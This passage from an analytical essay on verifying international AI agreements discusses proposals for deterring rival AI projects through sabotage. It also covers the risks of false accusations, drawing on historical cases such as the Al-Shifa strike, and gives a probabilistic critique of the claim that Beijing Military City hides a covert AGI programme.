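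Daley wants the parties to agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. The first response might be closer inspection, and a later one might be loss of access to the other side's markets. He also stresses speed, because a system that detects a forbidden run only after the operator has finished and copied the model is too late to give warning. Speed conflicts with caution, since each additional independent check takes time and a training run may last only a few months.

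### Sabotage and strikes

Some strategists expect states to go further than inspection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would have its project sabotaged by rivals. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and move to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The three compare this to nuclear deterrence and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and use inspections to reduce the risk of a mistake.

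The plan depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in *AI Frontiers* in 2025, argued that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the strategy assumes. A state could miss an advance that came from better algorithms, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Karl Mueller and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND also doubted that threats of preventive attack would produce stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage of an AI project would come before any attack and be based on an estimate.

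The authors' own record illustrates the difficulty. A few weeks before the paper appeared, Wang had made his unsupported claim about DeepSeek's H100s.

Deterrence might still work without perfect information. A state that believed its rivals would probably discover and attack a covert project might never begin one. But a government that expects rivals to attack on suspicion has a reason to hide lawful data centres, which would make the evidence harder to interpret.

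The United States has attacked a factory on indirect evidence. On 20 August 1998, after terrorists bombed two of its embassies in East Africa, it fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials said the factory had made the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. Their public evidence was a single soil sample, collected secretly near the plant, that contained a chemical used to make VX.

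According to Tucker, no independent laboratory had confirmed the result, nobody had tested control samples to see whether the chemical might have come from something else, such as a pesticide, and nobody had verified who had handled the sample. Scientists had criticised the yellow rain tests for the same omissions more than a decade earlier. The strike drew wide condemnation, and the factory's owner sued the US government.

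False accusations can also harm people who never made them. Leitenberg argues that the Korean War charges damage the Biological Weapons Convention and the rule against using biological weapons. Meselson and Robinson think a badly run investigation makes people doubt later ones, including correct ones. Scientists who had found the US evidence on yellow rain poor had an understandable reason to distrust US claims about Sverdlovsk, which were largely right.

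In AI, a false accusation would probably first hurt the accused company or country. It might lose customers or access to chips, and it could clear itself only by opening its facilities to people it had reason to distrust. Even then, it would have trouble proving that it had no other site. A rival that believed the accusation might speed up its own work or abandon an agreement that the accused was keeping. A prominent false accusation early on could also make governments slow to believe the next warning.

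### The claim about Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, which gives his personal opinion. Beijing Military City is a heavily guarded complex in the south-west of Beijing. Webster cites Financial Times reporting that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

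He argues that the complex could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. The site's military purpose would explain the guards, it has room to expand, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water. He adds that developers prefer to train on one large campus because chips at separate sites lose time exchanging data.

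Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex and that he is not a specialist in recognising it. He thinks the complex probably does serve as a protected command centre. But he adds that a government committed to a secret AGI programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but by this reasoning finding nothing could never count against the theory. American analysts reasoned in the same way about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

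The evidence he offers has a likelihood ratio close to one, because an army building a wartime command centre would also choose a large site, guard it closely and dig. The starting probability is low, since armies build many secret complexes and few can contain a frontier AI cluster.

The single-campus argument gives reason to think a covert project would need a large site, but it is not evidence about whether this site hosts one. It is also weaker now that developers are better at splitting a training run between sites.

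Evidence about power, cooling and chips could better separate the two explanations. A frontier cluster would need far more electricity and cooling than a command centre, and someone would have to supply its chips. Independent evidence of that power and cooling, and of the chip supply, would justify a request for inspection, though China has no obligation to accept one. On the present evidence, a government could accuse China only of building a guarded military complex, which China does not hide and which breaks no agreement on AI.
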